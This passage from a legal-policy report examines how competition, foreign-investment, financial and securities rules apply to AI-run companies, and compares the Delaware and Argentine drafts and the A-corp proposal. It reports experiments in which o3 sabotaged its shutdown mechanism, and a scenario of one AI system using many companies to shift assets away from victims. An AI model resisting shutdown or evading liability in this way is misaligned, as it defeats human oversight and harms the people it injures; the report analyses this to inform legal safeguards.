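AI direction could harm competition directly if the same system ran several companies that are supposed to compete. For example, the agent behind Company A might also run a third firm with 30 per cent of the $2 billion market. If the agent set prices for both firms with the same goal, they would behave like one competitor with 32 per cent, even though the test purchase would formally join only 2 per cent to 15. Adding the target's 15 per cent would give the agent 47 per cent and raise the index by 2 × 32 × 15 = 960 points instead of 60.

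How realistic this is depends on what the companies share. Two firms that license the same model but give it separate instructions and keep their data apart are like two firms that hire the same accountants. They may still make similar choices, possibly including similar prices, much as the two agents in Anthropic's shop had the same blind spots. The danger is much greater if one agent sees both firms' confidential plans or one operator writes the goals for both.

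Section 8 of the Clayton Act, the American law on shared directors, addresses the human version of this problem. It prohibits a person from serving as an officer or director of competing corporations above certain sizes, according to JD Supra's *Increases to U.S. Merger Notification Thresholds Announced (UPDATED)* (2026). A person on both boards could learn each firm's plans and discourage the firms from competing, and the ban applies even without proof that this happened.

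Section 8, as worded, does not cover the agent. An AI system is not a person, and Company A's agent is neither an officer nor a director. Each company could have a different human director and comply while one system made the decisions for both. The agencies might have a better case against a firm that operates the agent. They have long argued that a company can breach section 8 by placing different representatives on two competing boards, because it serves on both through them. A court would have to extend that theory considerably to cover an operator that has no board seats and whose software only advises the directors.

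Merger review can deal with part of the problem, but only when one of the companies buys another. Officials reviewing the test purchase could ask each side which system sets its prices, who writes that system's instructions and which other firms in the market use the same service. Nothing on the form would prompt them to ask, so they would first need to suspect a connection.

Outside mergers, the agencies would have to rely mainly on the general ban on agreements that restrain trade. The Justice Department used this ban, along with the law on monopolies, in its 2024 case against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' current confidential data to recommend rents. A similar order could keep an agent from using one client's plans when it sets another's prices. But to enforce the ban, the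 agencies would have to prove that the companies had an agreement, which would be difficult if each had hired the agent without knowing that its rival had too.

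## Reviewing who the buyer is

A merger authority normally clears a buyer that does not threaten competition, whoever is behind it. In some other reviews, officials can reject a buyer because of who it is, and these reviews come closest to a legal limit on hidden control. Governments screen investors, mostly foreign ones, for national security risks, and financial regulators judge whether the owners of banks and insurers are fit to own them. Stock-market rules also require large shareholders to identify themselves, but don't give anyone the power to refuse a buyer.

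### How foreign-investment screening works

CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, is a group of government departments and White House offices that the Treasury chairs. It reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business, and some smaller investments that come with access to sensitive information. Filing is usually voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* describes two exceptions, both for businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The parties must file if a foreign government is acquiring a substantial interest in such a business, or if the business makes critical technology subject to export controls.

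CFIUS has 45 days for a first review and can take another 45 for an investigation. It may clear the deal, attach conditions or refer it to the President, who has 15 days to decide and can prohibit the deal or order the buyer to sell. To do either, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens to impair national security (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If the parties never file, CFIUS can still review the deal years later, because its power to do so never expires (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, 2026).

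Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers British buyers as well as foreign ones. A buyer must notify the government before raising its stake above 25 per cent in a business in a listed sensitive sector, and a purchase that completes without approval is void. The government can also call in deals in other sectors for review up to five years after completion, including deals that give the buyer only material influence.

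The EU's revised rules on screening foreign investment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), came into force on 16 July 2026, but most of them apply only from 17 January 2028. Until then, a 2019 regulation and the member states' own laws govern screening. According to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, the requirement that every state have a screening system should change little, since 26 of the 27 already had one and Cyprus was about to follow. The bigger change is a common list of sensitive businesses that no foreign investor may buy into without permission.

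| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union, from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Foreign people, governments and entities, and any entity they control or could control | Any buyer | People without EU nationality, entities formed outside the EU, and the EU subsidiaries they control |
| Control | Power to decide important matters, by any means | More than 25% of shares or votes for compulsory notification; material influence for a call-in | Effective participation in management or control |
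| AI businesses | No separate category; filing is compulsory if they make export-controlled critical technology | A listed sector, for uses such as tracking people, advanced robotics and cyber security | Listed if they develop the most powerful general-purpose models, or models suited to defence or space |
| Time limit | 45 days, then 45, then 15 for the President | 30 working days, then 30, which the government can extend by 45 | 45 days, then an in-depth investigation with no limit in the regulation |
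| Who can block a deal | The President | A government minister | The member state where the target is |

The AI categories all describe the business for sale. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) stress that the American filing duty still depends on what that business makes or develops. An AI agent that runs the buyer does not trigger a review anywhere in the table.

### Who controls the buyer

The American definition of control fits an AI-directed company unusually well. The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, defines control as the power, "whether or not exercised", to decide important matters such as mergers, major spending and the dismissal of senior managers. That power may come from votes, board seats, contracts or "other means". In one of the regulation's examples, a fund that owns 7 per cent of a company controls it because the fund can also end the company's significant contracts.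 In another, an investor with 13 per cent and one of seven board seats does not have control.

The words "whether or not exercised" largely settle who controls Company A for this purpose. Its shareholder has the power to overrule the AI agent, so she controls the company even if she never uses that power.

The same words could also cover a foreign firm that runs the agent. If that firm can change the agent's goals, and through them what Company A buys, it arguably controls Company A by contract. An American company that a foreign person controls is also a foreign person. Company A's lawyers would reply that the firm owns no shares and only provides a service, but control under the regulation does not require owning shares. In an example that FindLaw reproduces, a foreign government controls a company because it has the right by law to appoint the board members.

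The EU regulation mentions "leverage resulting from supplier relationships" as one way to influence a company, and a firm that supplies a company's AI agent could have such leverage. But the regulation applies only to investors who make capital available to the European business. A foreign firm that sold an AI service to a European manufacturer would not be investing in that company, no matter how much the manufacturer came to depend on the service.

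Officials would also have to decide whose intentions matter. A risk matrix that CFIUS published in July 2026 treats threat as a function of "the intent and capability of a foreign person". An AI agent is not a person, so officials would look at whoever instructs it or could change its instructions. They might also worry about who trained the underlying model, since a laboratory in a hostile country could have built in behaviour that is unknown to the buyer and would not show up on an ownership chart.

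### When nobody can identify the owners

Under American rules, who must prove whether a buyer is foreign depends on where the buyer was formed. A company formed and run abroad counts as foreign unless it shows that Americans ultimately hold most of its equity, so one that cannot identify its owners remains foreign. The rules do not presume that an unidentified owner is foreign, so CFIUS can treat a Delaware company as a foreign buyer only if it finds a foreign person who controls the company, or could.

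CFIUS appears to have no jurisdiction over Company B if an American firm runs the AI agent, or if nobody does. Company B is a Delaware LLC with no members, so it has no foreign owner, and an AI agent has no nationality. If Company B had been formed and run abroad, it would count as foreign because it could not show that any American owned it.

The Treasury is considering a fast track for investors it already knows, and would ask them more searching questions. Its request for comments in the Federal Register (2026) calls checking an investor's independence from foreign adversaries "a core component" of its risk analysis. Milbank's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS “Known Investor” Program* (2026) lists ultimate beneficial ownership, voting structures and governance documents among the information the Treasury would collect. Swift and Soh (2026), in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility,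 and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, argue for strict conditions because investors use layered structures to hide their owners and evade scrutiny. They write for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a tough line on foreign adversaries. Because the fast track would be optional, an investor that could not explain its ownership would lose access to the faster review but keep the right to buy.

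In Britain, the government can reject a notification that does not contain enough information for it to reach a decision, and the review period does not start until it accepts one. A buyer that cannot explain its ownership may therefore never be able to lawfully complete a purchase in a listed sector.

The EU regulation is the only one of the three laws to address hidden ownership directly. Authorities must consider whether the investor has an "opaque ownership structure", meaning that its ownership or control is unclear, concealed or hard to determine. The definition lists nominees, multiple layers of companies and "other mechanisms" that obscure the beneficial owner's identity. An authority can also demand information from anyone in the investor's chain of control, normally within 15 days.

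Under this regulation, a beneficial owner is a human who owns or controls the investor, ultimately benefits from the investment, or is the person on whose behalf someone else makes it. If no such human can be found, the highest identifiable company or trust in the chain counts as the beneficial owner. The regulation had to allow this because a listed company may have no dominant human shareholder. Under anti-money-laundering law, a company can never be a beneficial owner.

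Company B could use this provision to argue that it is its own beneficial owner and has concealed nothing. That might be a correct reading of the definition, but an authority could still reply that it is unclear who controls Company B, particularly if nobody can explain who set the agent's goals. Company A has a better answer because its owner is on record, but an official who knew that the owner read nothing might doubt that the record showed who was in control.

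An authority may block a deal only if it concludes that the investment is likely to harm security or public order and that no milder measure would work. The buyer's opacity alone is not enough. Milder measures include changing how the target company is governed, so an authority might let an AI-directed buyer proceed on condition that a human board runs the European business.

### Fitness tests for the owners of banks and insurers

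Banks and insurers hold money that they owe to other people, sometimes for decades. A reckless owner could drain a life insurer long before its customers made their claims. Regulators therefore approve new owners in advance, whatever their nationality. The EU's screening regulation leaves these approvals in place and separate from its own, so a foreign buyer may need both kinds of approval.

| Target | Stake that triggers review | Time limit | Who can refuse |
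|---|---|---|---|
| American bank | 25% of the votes, or 10% in many cases | 60 days, with possible extensions | A federal banking regulator |
| American insurer | Usually 10% of the votes | Varies by state | The state's insurance regulator |
| EU bank or insurer | 10% of the capital or votes, or significant influence | 60 working days, plus pauses for missing information | The European Central Bank for banks in the euro area; otherwise usually a national authority |
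| UK bank or insurer | 10% of the shares or votes, or significant influence | 60 working days, plus pauses for missing information | The Prudential Regulation Authority |

(A company that buys an American bank generally has to seek the Federal Reserve's approval to become a bank holding company instead of using the 60-day procedure.)

EU and UK regulators apply nearly identical criteria. They consider the buyer's reputation and financial soundness, the reputation and experience of anyone who will run the business, whether the bank or insurer can keep meeting its legal requirements, and any suspicion of money laundering. American bank regulators look at the buyer's finances, competence, experience and integrity, and most states apply similar tests to buyers of insurers.

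These tests are much more demanding than a passport check. A nominee like Ana, who fronts for the banned fraudster Karl, could prove her identity in minutes, but she would struggle to explain where she got the money to buy a bank or what she planned to do with it. The tests also cover the people who will run the business, so a regulator can ask who will set an insurer's premiums and pay its claims. An AI agent doing that work would have no experience or reputation of the kind the tests are meant to assess, so the regulator would have to judge the humans who supervise it.

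Regulators in all these systems can also object because the buyer has not supplied the information they need. They do not have to prove that a hidden owner exists or is dangerous.

### Two buyers that could not explain their ownership

In December 2017, New Zealand's Overseas Investment Office refused to let HNA, a Chinese conglomerate, buy the finance company UDC for NZ$660 million. HNA had not given the office enough information about who owned and controlled it. A few months earlier, HNA had named a New York charity as its largest shareholder. The charity had received its stake of almost 30 per cent from a little-known businessman. New Zealand's law required officials to assess the character and business experience of the people in control, which they could not do without knowing who those people were.

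Another Chinese group, Anbang, agreed in 2015 to buy an American insurer, Fidelity & Guaranty Life, for about $1.6 billion. CFIUS cleared the deal. New York's insurance regulator then asked about Anbang's shareholders, reportedly including family ties between some of them, and in 2016 Anbang withdrew its application there. The parties abandoned the deal the following year. The regulator never formally refused the application, but the case shows that a buyer can pass a national-security review while a financial regulator still has concerns about who owns it.

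Both groups had human owners of some kind, whom they would not or could not fully identify. Company B could truthfully reply that it has no human owners, but that would not help, because a regulator who must assess the people in control would have nobody to assess.

### Who reports when an AI agent trades and votes

A buyer of listed shares may have to identify itself long before it makes a takeover offer. Under section 13(d) of America's Securities Exchange Act, anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a class of a listed company's voting shares must file a public report within five business days. Until 2024 the deadline was ten days. The report covers the buyer's identity, the source of its money and its plans for the company. Investors who don't seek to influence control can usually file a shorter form.

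The duty falls on the "beneficial owner", which here means any person who has or shares the power to vote or sell the shares, regardless of who receives the dividends. A company can be a beneficial owner, and the same shares can have several.

If Company A's agent bought 6 per cent of a listed retailer and decided how to vote the shares, the agent would have no duty to report because it is not a person. Company A would have to report, and so would its shareholder, because she can direct what the company does with the shares. The form has no specific question about whether software makes the decisions, but it covers contracts concerning the shares, so a contract that gave an outside firm power over them should appear there.

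That firm might have to report too. Suppose ten investors each own 0.9 per cent of the retailer and each gives the same firm full discretion to trade and vote through its AI agent. The firm then has voting power over 9 per cent and must report, as a human fund manager would, even though each client is far below the 5 per cent threshold. If the ten investors instead license the same model separately and keep the final say, nobody has to report unless they have agreed to act together, even if the model casts all ten votes the same way.

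Company B would report in its own name and would have no human controller to list. The Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a late or misleading report, but it cannot stop Company B from buying the shares just because no human controls it.

### The test purchase with three different targets

Suppose first that the $200 million target is an American insurer. Company A would need the state regulator's approval, and its shareholder would have to disclose her background, her plans for the insurer, who would run it and where the money came from. If Company A borrowed the whole price at 8 per cent, it would owe $16 million a year in interest, which is 40 per cent of its sales. A regulator would suspect that she meant to pay this out of the insurer's funds. The regulator might approve the purchase if she had solid finance and kept experienced managers in charge, but would have good grounds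 to refuse if the agent was going to run the insurer. Company B would almost certainly fail to get approval, because it could not name anyone for the regulator to assess.

If the target is an American defence supplier, Company A may face less scrutiny of its identity. CFIUS has no role if Company A's shareholder is American and no foreign firm controls the agent. Company B may also escape review, for the reasons given above. If the supplier does classified work, however, its senior managers must hold security clearances, and the Defense Department examines changes of ownership for foreign influence. An AI agent cannot hold a clearance, so either buyer would have to leave the classified business to cleared humans or risk losing the contracts.

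The same purchase would be harder in Europe. If the supplier were British, both companies would have to notify the government, whatever their nationality, and Company B would struggle to submit an acceptable notification. In an EU country, both would count as foreign investors because they were formed in Delaware. From January 2028 they would need permission to buy a maker of military goods, and the reviewing authority would have to consider whether their ownership was opaque.

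None of these reviews is likely to stop either company from buying an ordinary retailer. American and British law do not require approval of a retailer's owner, and retail is not on the EU's common list, though a member state may screen more than the list requires. An authority might intervene if the retailer held sensitive data on millions of people or had a warehouse beside a military base. Otherwise, Company B could buy a chain of shops without any official asking who controls the buyer.

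### Whether to review the buyer in every large acquisition

Lawmakers concerned about this result could require officials to review the buyer's identity in every acquisition above a certain size. Competition authorities already receive notice of the larger deals, so officials would at least know which deals to review. The review would also happen before the purchase, and blocking a purchase does far less damage than ordering a sale later.

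The obvious objection to screening every large acquisition is the workload and delay. CFIUS dealt with 347 transactions in 2025 (207 full notices and 140 short declarations), according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026). American merger authorities receive more than seven times as many notifications in a year. Screening is slow even at its present scale. CFIUS cleared 67 per cent of its 2025 cases in the first stage, but 114 of the 207 full notices went on to an investigation, as MyChesCo's *CFIUS Handles 347 Filings as Foreign Deal Scrutiny Stays High* reports. Gaps in government funding also paused the committee's review deadlines for more than 120 days in total. If every large acquisition had needed its approval, those gaps would have held up much of the country's takeover market.

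Political misuse is a more serious worry, because a government that can refuse a buyer for who it is can easily use that power to favour its friends. In January 2025, President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel on national-security grounds, although Japan is a close American ally. President Trump allowed the same company to buy it five months later, after the companies agreed to give the government a "golden share" with a veto over some decisions. American courts have very little power to review the merits of such decisions. The EU regulation offers better protection, since it requires authorities to hear the parties before imposing conditions or a ban and gives the parties a right to go to court. Even so, "public order" is a broad enough term that a government could use it against an investor it dislikes.

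A broader version of CFIUS would also be a poor fit, because CFIUS looks for hostile foreign investors and neither test company needs to have any. The fitness test for insurers is better at exposing a director who reads nothing, but applying it to every industry would have officials deciding who is competent to own a chain of shoe shops. Strict tests make sense for companies that hold customers' savings, but not for shops, whose customers can go elsewhere if the business is badly run.

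A narrower rule would avoid most of these drawbacks. Officials could refuse a large acquisition only if the buyer failed to name a human with the legal power to overrule its decisions and the duty to answer for them. They could not consider that person's nationality, politics or talent, which would leave little room for favouritism. Most buyers could comply in a few lines. The rule would stop Company B but not Company A, which would name its shareholder, who has the power to overrule the agent but never uses it.

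## Judging proposed laws for companies run by AI

Lawmakers designed the existing checks for companies that humans run, so an AI-directed company passes or fails them largely by accident. Delaware and Argentina have each drafted a law that would explicitly allow AI agents to run companies, and Arbel and colleagues have proposed a third. Such laws could bring AI-directed companies into the open, with a named owner and money set aside for people they harm. They could also give AI agents a secure legal form, one that no longer depends on a court accepting a disputed reading of the LLC statutes, such as Bayern's.

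These designs have precursors in laws on decentralised autonomous organisations. Since 2021, for example, Wyoming has let an LLC register as one, and the LLC's members can leave some decisions to programs on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger). Those programs mostly carry out rules that somebody wrote in advance, whereas an AI agent would also decide matters that nobody had foreseen.

### How Delaware's trial would work

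The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), and a supervised trial to test it. The draft is dated 2 June and has no sponsor's name or bill number. In November, Quinn still described it as a plan.

An AIC has exactly one member, and its manager must be an AI agent. The draft counts an AI agent as a "person" when the word refers to the manager, which removes the doubt about whether an agent like Company B's can be manager. The company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation, and its founding document must describe its business. If the company loses its agent, the member runs the business and has 30 days to appoint another, so an owner who wanted to keep running it personally would need a different kind of company.

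During the trial, nobody can form an AIC without six votes from a committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. Applicants describe what they want to test, the risks to customers and outsiders, and how they would wind the test down. They can also request exemptions from particular state rules, but the agency that enforces a rule can refuse. Criminal and consumer-protection laws still apply, and a participant can still owe damages. A test may last up to 24 months.

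The draft also restricts an AIC to testing its business with "counterparties", which it defines as entities, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Andon Labs' gift shop therefore could not take part. The restriction keeps ordinary consumers from losing money in a deal with an AIC, but it does not protect a pedestrian who is run over by an AIC's delivery robot.

### Whether a human must own an AIC

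The draft's chapter on AICs allows the member to be a human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. But the chapter on the trial, which overrides it, admits only entities. A human therefore cannot apply, and the committee has to look behind every applicant to find a human.

The draft may not succeed. A corporation that applies must have at least one human director, but an LLC needs no human manager and, if Bayern is right, perhaps no human member. An AIC may not be the member of another AIC, but the draft does not prevent it from owning an ordinary LLC that is the member of a second AIC.

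The draft does require some humans. The applicant names a point of contact for the committee, and a "member representative" can act on the member's behalf. The AIC also needs a registered agent, a local firm that accepts legal papers and must have a human on the premises during business hours. None of these people has to own anything, understand the AI agent or supervise it. A nominee like Ana, who serves as Karl's director, could just as easily serve as the member representative.

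The application form covers convictions and investigations of the applicant and its key personnel, but it has no express question about who owns the applicant. The committee can add any questions it considers necessary, and it should add one about ownership because FinCEN no longer collects that information for Delaware companies.

A sale could also give the company an owner the committee never vetted. The member may transfer its whole interest to anyone eligible to be a member, as long as it amends the operating agreement and the founding document. The new owner takes on all the old one's obligations, but the transfer section does not require the committee's consent. Since the draft defines a participant as the AIC's sole member, the state could argue that the approval belongs to the original applicant and lapses when that applicant sells. That reading is reasonable, but the draft would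 be safer if it expressly required consent.

### The capital test

An AIC must be "adequately capitalized", which means that it meets five conditions:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for its kind of business.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets exceed its total liabilities plus a minimum amount.
- It holds at least that minimum amount in cash or securities that it can quickly turn into cash.

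The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose it is $100,000, and an AIC has assets of $400,000 and liabilities of $320,000. Its assets would have to exceed

$320,000 + $100,000 = $420,000,

so it fails, even though it owns $80,000 more than it owes. The member would have to put in more than $20,000. If only $60,000 of the company's assets were cash, the member would have to add $40,000 in cash to meet the last condition, which would also satisfy the other one.

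Liabilities include contingent liabilities, such as a lawsuit the company may lose, but the draft has no method for valuing them. Suppose an AIC has assets of $400,000, ordinary debts of $200,000 and a 5 per cent chance of losing a $1 million claim. If the claim is valued at its expected cost of $50,000, the company needs more than $350,000 in assets and passes. Valuing the claim in full raises the requirement to more than $1.3 million, so the company fails.

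If the company fails the test, the member keeps ordinary limited liability, which does not depend on capital, so the member does not automatically have to pay the company's debts. But the member loses an additional protection, which prevents anyone from holding it liable on the ground that the AIC was merely its instrument or agent. A person injured while the company was $20,000 short could therefore make that argument, though a court might still reject it. The test applies to the company's position at the time of the harmful act, so two people injured a week apart could have different rights.

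Capital does not protect a member who uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful breach of the law, or who allows it to do business that the member "should have known" was outside its stated purpose. A member who never read the agent's reports would have trouble keeping this protection if the AIC did such business.

The most important uncertainty in the draft is how far the member's duty to add capital extends. The member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary" to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and a creditor can enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC with assets of $400,000 and no debts injures someone and a court orders it to pay $3 million. The AIC would then need more than $3.1 million in assets, so the member would apparently owe it more than $2.7 million. But a different section states that the member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise"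 merely because it is the member.

A court would have to reconcile the top-up duty with the limit on liability. If the duty prevails, limited liability largely disappears whenever an AIC causes serious harm. If the limit prevails, the duty covers only some shortfalls, and the victim bears most of the loss. The legislature should decide which rule prevails, because the answer determines whether an AIC is safer for outsiders than an ordinary LLC.

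Even under a strict top-up duty, the member can pay only what it owns. The draft requires an applicant to prove at the start that it is adequately capitalised, but it requires neither later financial checks nor liability insurance. A wealthy parent could own a thinly funded LLC that owned a thinly funded AIC, and a victim would have to go through both to reach the parent's assets. The committee can attach conditions to its approval, so it could require insurance or a guarantee from the parent.

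### What officials and customers could find out

Investigators would have far better evidence about an AIC than about Company A, and would not have to infer who made a decision from how quickly a director approved it. The agent and the member must each document every action in a signed record. In the trial, records include everything the agent receives as input or creates as output. The participant keeps the business records of the test for at least two years after leaving the trial, and the Secretary of State can inspect them on request.

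The Delaware House of Representatives draft also presumes that the AIC knows any fact its agent holds or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. This would make it hard for a company to benefit from a human's ignorance of what its software had detected, which the traditional German and Swiss approach sometimes allows. The presumption may go too far, because a model trained on most published science could arguably derive almost any known hazard from its training.

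A similar presumption treats the agent as having intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen. That would help a Delaware court in a fraud case, where the lack of a human mind might otherwise be a defence. It would not bind the federal agencies that must prove a purpose of avoiding merger review.

Customers would learn less than officials would. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must name its member, explain that the test is temporary and give the expected end date. It must also mention the liability protections and make clear that Delaware does not endorse the business. It does not have to disclose its capital or who owns the member. The founding document is public, but it may contain only a few items, such as the member's name and the company's purpose.

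Everything an applicant submits to the committee is confidential, including the proof of capital, although the committee may share it with other authorities. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an application may describe unreleased technology. But a supplier considering giving an AIC $50,000 of credit would want to know whether it currently passes the capital test. The state could publish a yes or no without revealing trade secrets.

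### Stopping the agent and closing the company

Applicants must swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent, and must describe emergency measures for stopping it. The draft does not require them to demonstrate that they can stop it. A cautious committee would require them to switch the agent off for a day and keep the business running without it.

The Secretary of State can end a participant's test at once and order the AIC dissolved on "reasonable grounds to believe" that the participant is breaking the law or is about to. The Secretary can also do this for conduct that is harmful to Delaware's residents or contrary to public policy. The participant can appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary chairs, and the draft rules out any further appeal. A fast shutdown is valuable when software is causing harm, but a lawful business could be dissolved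 without a judge considering the case. Letting the participant go to court after the shutdown would reduce safety only slightly.

A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that lacks capital, acts outside its purpose or breaks the law, though this route is slower.

An AIC also dissolves as soon as it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change that, so the 90-day window that Bayern's argument relies on would not exist. But a dissolved AIC may keep trading for a reasonable time to preserve the value of its assets, and the draft does not end the agent's authority during that period. Software on a rented server keeps running until somebody stops it, so a dissolution order might have little immediate effect if the only people who knew how to stop it worked for a member that no longer exists. Lawmakers could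 require each member to leave the registered agent a way to shut the software down.

The draft is also unclear about what happens when the trial ends. A participant must stop offering the tested service within 60 days of the end of its test, but the draft does not expressly dissolve the AIC, which otherwise has "perpetual duration". The Act would expire 36 months after enactment and does not specify which law would then govern any surviving AICs.

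### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's proposal covers AI much more briefly. The Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades*, the government's preliminary draft of a new companies law, has one article on the "sociedad automatizada", or automated company. Any type of company counts as one if it pursues its business through AI agents or autonomous algorithms and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. It has to declare this in its statutes and include "Automatizada" in its name.

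The definition of an automated company depends on who does the work rather than who makes the decisions. A warehouse business with 200 human packers would not qualify, even if an AI agent gave them their orders. An unstaffed car park might qualify if its software were autonomous enough, even though its human owner set every price.

An automated company still needs an owner. The draft defines a company as formed by "one or more persons", and the statutes must give each partner's name or registration details, tax number and address. But a partner can be another company, so human shareholders are optional. The articles on identification do not require the company to name the human behind a corporate partner, so an official would have to rely on anti-money-laundering rules to identify that person.

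The draft is stricter about fronts. It prohibits hidden partners and people who lend their names, and makes them liable without limit if the company cannot pay. If Ana and Karl ran their haulage company in Argentina, its creditors could pursue both of them. The rule would not apply to Ana if she really owned the company and obeyed an AI agent, because the agent is not a partner.

When an automated company's AI system harms somebody, the company pays for the harm from its own assets, and the article sets no minimum for those assets. If a company with $50,000 caused $500,000 of harm, the victim would normally recover a tenth of the loss, since partners risk only what they agreed to contribute. A court can hold the company's partners or controllers liable if somebody used the company to break the law or frustrate the rights of others. The victim would not have to prove an intention to defraud,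 but under the draft, judges should use this power sparingly.

The draft also provides for dissolving any company whose main, continuing activity is criminal. Partners are then liable for the company's debts unless they can show good faith, which a partner who had read none of the agent's reports might well claim. A registrar with doubts about an automated company could do little in advance, because the draft forbids registries from issuing resolutions that restrict the law or add conditions to it.

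Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the proposal before the Senate in June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) quotes him as seeing no reason to think that such companies would be less safe. But hardly any evidence about them exists, so the burden of proof should fall on those who consider them safe. The bill then stalled until the governing party revived the committee debate on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) noted that the automated company was among the bill's most criticised features.

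Within days the government agreed to change it. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, promised "responsables físicos", meaning humans who would be responsible. But she then said the managing body should include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. El Día concludes that this rules out a company with no human participation. It would do so only if the final wording requires that legal person to have a human in charge.

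Argentina's Congress is unlikely to settle the matter this year. The bill was still in a Senate committee in late August. On 30 November the government called Congress into an extraordinary session for all of December. Under the constitution, such a session can deal only with matters on the government's list, and the bill is not among the 11 items listed in La Brújula 24's *El Gobierno oficializó las sesiones extraordinarias* (2026).

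The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate bill on the website of the lower house (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación), includes "human responsibility" in its title. Its summary covers automated companies, blockchain organisations and the identification of real owners. It also provides for registration within 24 hours, which would suit human founders but make it easy to create companies in bulk.

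### Telling one AI system from its copies

Arbel and colleagues use an imaginary case to show how difficult it is to blame the right AI system. A man lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents from several other developers. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. One of the agents authorised the connection, but nobody can tell which, and some no longer exist.

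The law can respond by finding the human responsible for each agent, which the paper describes as essential but insufficient. Agents make many decisions that no human reviews, so the paper also argues for penalties that influence the agents themselves. Such a penalty must affect something the agent cares about, which is hard to identify because agents can be copied.

The paper explains why with twins called Anna and Betty. If the law always punishes Anna for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop, so the law should treat the twins as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty all her property before the court can take it, so the law should treat them as one agent.

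AI systems might resemble either pair. The authors cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt said the copy was the only one and added that it would never run again. The authors infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The evidence is thin because the added sentence changed more than one thing at once and the models were from 2025.

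The proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, removes the need to count copies of an AI. Its human owner gives an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and an action legally counts as the company's only if it carries that certificate. The manager can pass limited permissions to other agents, but it has good reason to be careful, since an agent with different goals could waste the company's money and computing power. Companies that delegate badly should eventually run out of both. The companies that survive are expected to behave like single agents with consistent goals, however many copies they contain, so a fine on the company would affect every copy.

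The certificate works well for contracts and payments, where the other side can refuse to deal without one. It is less useful for accidents and crimes. In the internet case, for example, an agent could have connected through a neighbour's network without a certificate. A law based on this design would also have to hold a company liable for harm done without a certificate, perhaps whenever the harmful agent was running on computing power the company had paid for.

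Copies spread across different companies, as in Hoel and Aguirre's warning, are a greater problem. This is the second pair of twins again, with companies in place of people. Suppose an AI system runs 100 companies with the same goal, each holding $100,000. One of them earns $400,000 by dumping waste and pays it to a sister company for services that never took place. A court then awards the victims $1 million, but they recover only the $100,000 the company has left, so the group gains $300,000.

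Courts can reverse payments meant to defeat creditors, and they sometimes treat sister companies as a single business. Both remedies work if somebody finds the payments in time, which is much harder when the money passes through fifty companies in an afternoon. The A-corp's human owner also helps, because if one person owns all 100 companies, an official can group them by owner and hold that person responsible for harm that was reasonably avoidable. If each company has a different nominee, the official must again check whether each declared owner is the real one.

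A rule that grouped companies by who controls their agents would address the warning more directly. If the same operator or AI system ran several companies, a victim of one could claim against the assets of all of them. The rule would not cover firms that licensed the same model but gave it their own instructions and kept their money separate.

Delaware's draft has a cruder defence against copying, which is to require an application for each innovation. To get 100 AICs, an AI system would have to put 100 proposals before the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. This would work during a small trial, but a permanent law with automatic registration would remove the defence.

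### Comparing the designs

| | Delaware draft | Argentine draft | A-corp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named human | A contact and a representative, but not necessarily an owner | Not necessarily, since a partner can be a company; the government has promised a responsible human or legal person | Yes, as owner |
| Capital | Assets must exceed liabilities by a set minimum, with the same minimum in cash | No minimum in the article on automated companies | The company holds the money and computing power its agents need |
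| Records | A signed record of every action, mostly confidential | A public file on each company, without its accounts | A digital certificate on every action the company takes |
| Power to shut down | The member must be able to terminate the agent, and the state can dissolve the company | Dissolution if the main activity is criminal | Penalties can take away the assets the agents depend on |

Delaware's draft has the strongest rules on records and shutdown, and the A-corp proposal has the strongest on the human owner. A legislature could combine them by requiring every AIC to name the human who ultimately owns or controls its member, and to keep that name up to date. Argentina's draft would need capital and shutdown rules before it offered outsiders comparable protection.

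### Whether to allow AI-run companies at all

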